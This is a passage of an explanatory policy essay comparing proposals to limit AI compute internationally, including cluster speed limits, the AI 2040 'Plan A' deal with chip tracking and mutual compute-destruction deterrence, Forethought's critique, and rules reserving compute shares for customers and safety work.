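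To give this guarantee, a stock cap would have to hold a whole country to 79,000 H100s, while a speed limit would let the country keep a million chips in 13 separate clusters. But the speed limit works only if the clusters can't train a model together. If all 13 joined one run and slow connections halved their efficiency, they would need about two months. A speed limit must therefore also restrict the links between sites or count cooperating sites as one cluster.

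If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the guaranteed year would shrink to about 40 days within two years, so the parties would have to lower the speed limit as well as the run cap.

The Scher draft sets the same kind of limit at a much lower level. It allows uninspected clusters up to 16 H100s, which amounts to a speed limit of 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

### Plan A: track the chips and let compute grow

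*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project is a group of forecasters known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. It presents the deal, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two countries would gain control of the chips. They would instruct designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check that they comply. They would find existing chips through sales records and the visible size of large data centres, then move them to jointly audited "whitesites". The project estimates they could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The technology for monitoring the sites would take another one to two years to develop.

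Plan A limits what models can do rather than setting one fixed limit on FLOP. Companies would keep training and selling models under a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would pause when models were about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those models to work on AI safety. Companies would have to publish their research, and a joint body called the Consortium would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use.

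Compute would keep growing under a loose production cap. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year in the production of robots and compute. AI chip sales have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, so the limit would not restrict anyone at today's pace. In the scenario, the limit would restrict production because demand from an economy full of AI and robots grows even faster. The US cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 250 times all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would auction permits for the new capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens.

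The plan would also change how compute is divided between countries. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the shares of world compute before the deal at 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else. By 2040, the United States would have 35 per cent, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. The US advantage over China would shrink from tenfold to less than twofold, much as it would under generous headroom.

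Letting compute grow is partly a defence against hidden projects. A reply under the project's post *Additional research for Plan A* says that new algorithms spread to covert projects but new compute does not. A hidden project therefore falls further behind if legal progress comes mainly from compute. The same discussion quotes the plan's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute before the deal without leaving clear evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection.

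That many chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 19 days, but Plan A accepts the risk because legal projects would have far more compute. In a reply under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a team member estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The estimate comes from the team's own model, and the team says it remains very uncertain about covert projects.

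### Putting each side's data centres within the other's reach

Plan A relies on a threat that it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China detected a violation, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the American sites, and the United States could do the same to China's. Factories and robots would also be in zones that the other side could destroy.

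Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed a related form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Under Plan A, the treaty itself would provide the means of sabotage, because the parties would agree in advance where the hardware goes.

#### The compute that builds up under the deal

Forethought objects that a breakdown would become much more dangerous as the stock of compute grows. It uses the project's figures, in which the world's compute increases about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about a day if it collapsed in 2040. The project's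 team puts the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades before 2040 at about half.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the alternative is. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster would do little more harm. If there would otherwise be no intelligence explosion and the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, the extra compute could make things much worse.

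The plan calls for destroying the compute if somebody cheats, but Forethought doubts this would happen in time. Detection might take days, and a violator could copy its model out of the data centre before the attack. The violator might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend the site.

Forethought's greatest doubt is whether the other side would choose to attack. If China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's, and this threat would discourage an attack as it does in nuclear deterrence. Most of the physical economy could also be at stake. China would also end up relatively weaker, because each country would keep some compute in protected storage in proportion to its holdings before the deal, so mutual destruction would restore the US advantage of 10 to 1.

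Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could launch the attack without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but also the last chance to recognise a false alarm before the attack destroys much of a country's economy.

#### Capping compute instead

Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments ban new AI compute and chip factories and let software improve slowly. It argues that this choice is easier to reverse, because governments could build more compute later, whereas reversing a build-up would mean destroying valuable data centres and factories. One drawback is that models improved through software may be harder to understand than larger models that reason in readable text. Another is that better software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does.

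The AI Futures Project partly agrees. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version of the plan that mainly limited compute could answer Forethought's objection and would be easier to enforce. In the discussion of the project's announcement of the plan, one participant estimates that heavy restrictions on compute supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, but gives no calculation.

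Hidden chips would matter more under a strict compute cap, though. A covert site with 100,000 H100s would be insignificant beside the billions of H100-equivalents in Plan A, but it could become a serious rival if governments had held legal compute down for a decade. A strict cap therefore requires a better initial inventory of chips than Plan A does.

### Whether governments could agree to Plan A and run it

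The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is incomplete because it lacks procedures for making decisions. The Consortium would have to decide when to raise the capability ceiling, which algorithms to forbid and what evidence would justify an attack. If the United States and China had equal votes, either could block an increase in the ceiling. Adding more members might break such ties, but a participant in the discussion of the critique doubts that China would accept a body in which other countries could outvote it.

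Scher and colleagues address decision-making in more detail. Their draft gives decisions to an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties must consent. The two could still deadlock, but that would do less damage to a treaty with a fixed ban than to one that must keep approving new capabilities.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario assumes the political change it needs without explaining how it would happen. A government may be able to count chips and inspect data centres but unwilling to let a rival do the same. Friedman notes that the people who wrote the plan each give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening.

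According to an author's reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the plan depends on the US government changing course and so probably won't happen. Political will may grow as AI affects more people's lives, but covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts late, according to the same reply. In the scenario, China has reason to sign because it shares some American fears about AI and would gain from an enforced tie while it is behind.

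*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, whose author does not endorse the plan, adds that lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments looked impossible before COVID-19. The example shows how quickly a crisis can change domestic politics. It is weaker evidence that a crisis could lead to a treaty, because governments did not need a rival's consent to impose lockdowns or make payments.

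Even if the United States and China both wanted a deal, they would have to agree on the size of the caps. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the caps on robots and compute would be the hardest part to negotiate because no obvious formula would satisfy both countries. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, presumably in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country had when they signed.

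### Limiting the share of compute used for research

In August 2026, members of the same group published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a plan for the United States alone that limits none of the three quantities. They suggest starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. After that, companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety work. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check these percentages.

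The auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety research. Companies would have to publish almost all the code and results from the 25 per cent, which would discourage them from using it to gain an advantage over competitors. The government would measure how fast models were improving and adjust the shares.

These minimums would leave a company 5 per cent of its compute for unpublished research. For a company with 1.3 million H100-equivalents, that is 65,000, enough for about 8 × 10^26 FLOP a year at 40 per cent utilisation. The company could train a model each year using more compute than Grok 4 did, but it would have none left for other unpublished research. If its total compute grew 2.5-fold, its compute for unpublished research would grow by the same factor.

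Lifland and colleagues also suggest letting companies divide their compute as they like, but allowing them to automate AI research only with older models, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Eventually, independent assessors could estimate the risk that each company creates and hold it below a maximum. Lifland and colleagues consider this last system the best if done well, but also the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. A related proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP) would shift resources towards applications or safer research only after automated AI research crossed a specified risk threshold.

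Lifland and colleagues think their domestic options could also suit an international agreement, with some changes. But rival states would find it difficult to check that each was reserving a minimum share of its compute for customers. Inspectors would need to know a country's total compute, and hidden chips would escape the rule. They would also need to know who the customers were, because a government could set up a company that bought AI services and used them for research. It could also pass off the generation of training attempts as customer work.

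Counting the text that leaves a site would help a little. A site with 100,000 H100s running a trillion-parameter model could produce up to 20 million tokens a second, so 70 per cent of those chips should send out up to 14 million. But models also produce reasoning that customers never see, and an operator could send meaningless text to an accomplice. Inspectors could not read the messages without invading the privacy of real customers.

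Published safety work is easier to check, because the other country can read it and repeat a sample of it. But governments would want to keep security-sensitive research secret, and every exception would make the 25 per cent harder to verify. Inspectors would also need to be very accurate, because if they overestimated the permitted uses by 5 percentage points, a country could do twice as much private research as the rule allowed.

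A share would also preserve the leader's advantage. If two countries have stocks of 10 million and 2 million H100-equivalents, a 5 per cent allowance gives them 500,000 and 100,000 for private research, which keeps the ratio at 5 to 1. The rule therefore suits a government regulating its own companies much better than a treaty between rivals.

The four designs compare as follows:

| Proposal | What it caps | What it only monitors | What it leaves free |
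|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Runs above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training; unmonitored clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; some AI research | Runs from 10^22 FLOP, chip stocks and new chips | Each country's total compute, and use of existing models |
| *A Narrow Path* | Runs above 10^27 FLOP and the speed of each cluster | Runs above 10^25 FLOP, through licences | Number of clusters, if they stay separate |
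| Plan A | Model capability, dangerous algorithms and growth in compute production | Location and use of AI chips | Size of runs under the capability ceiling; consumer chips unless their output about doubles |
| Lifland and colleagues, using minimum shares | Share of compute for private research, 5 per cent in the example | Model capability | Size of runs, total compute and chip production |
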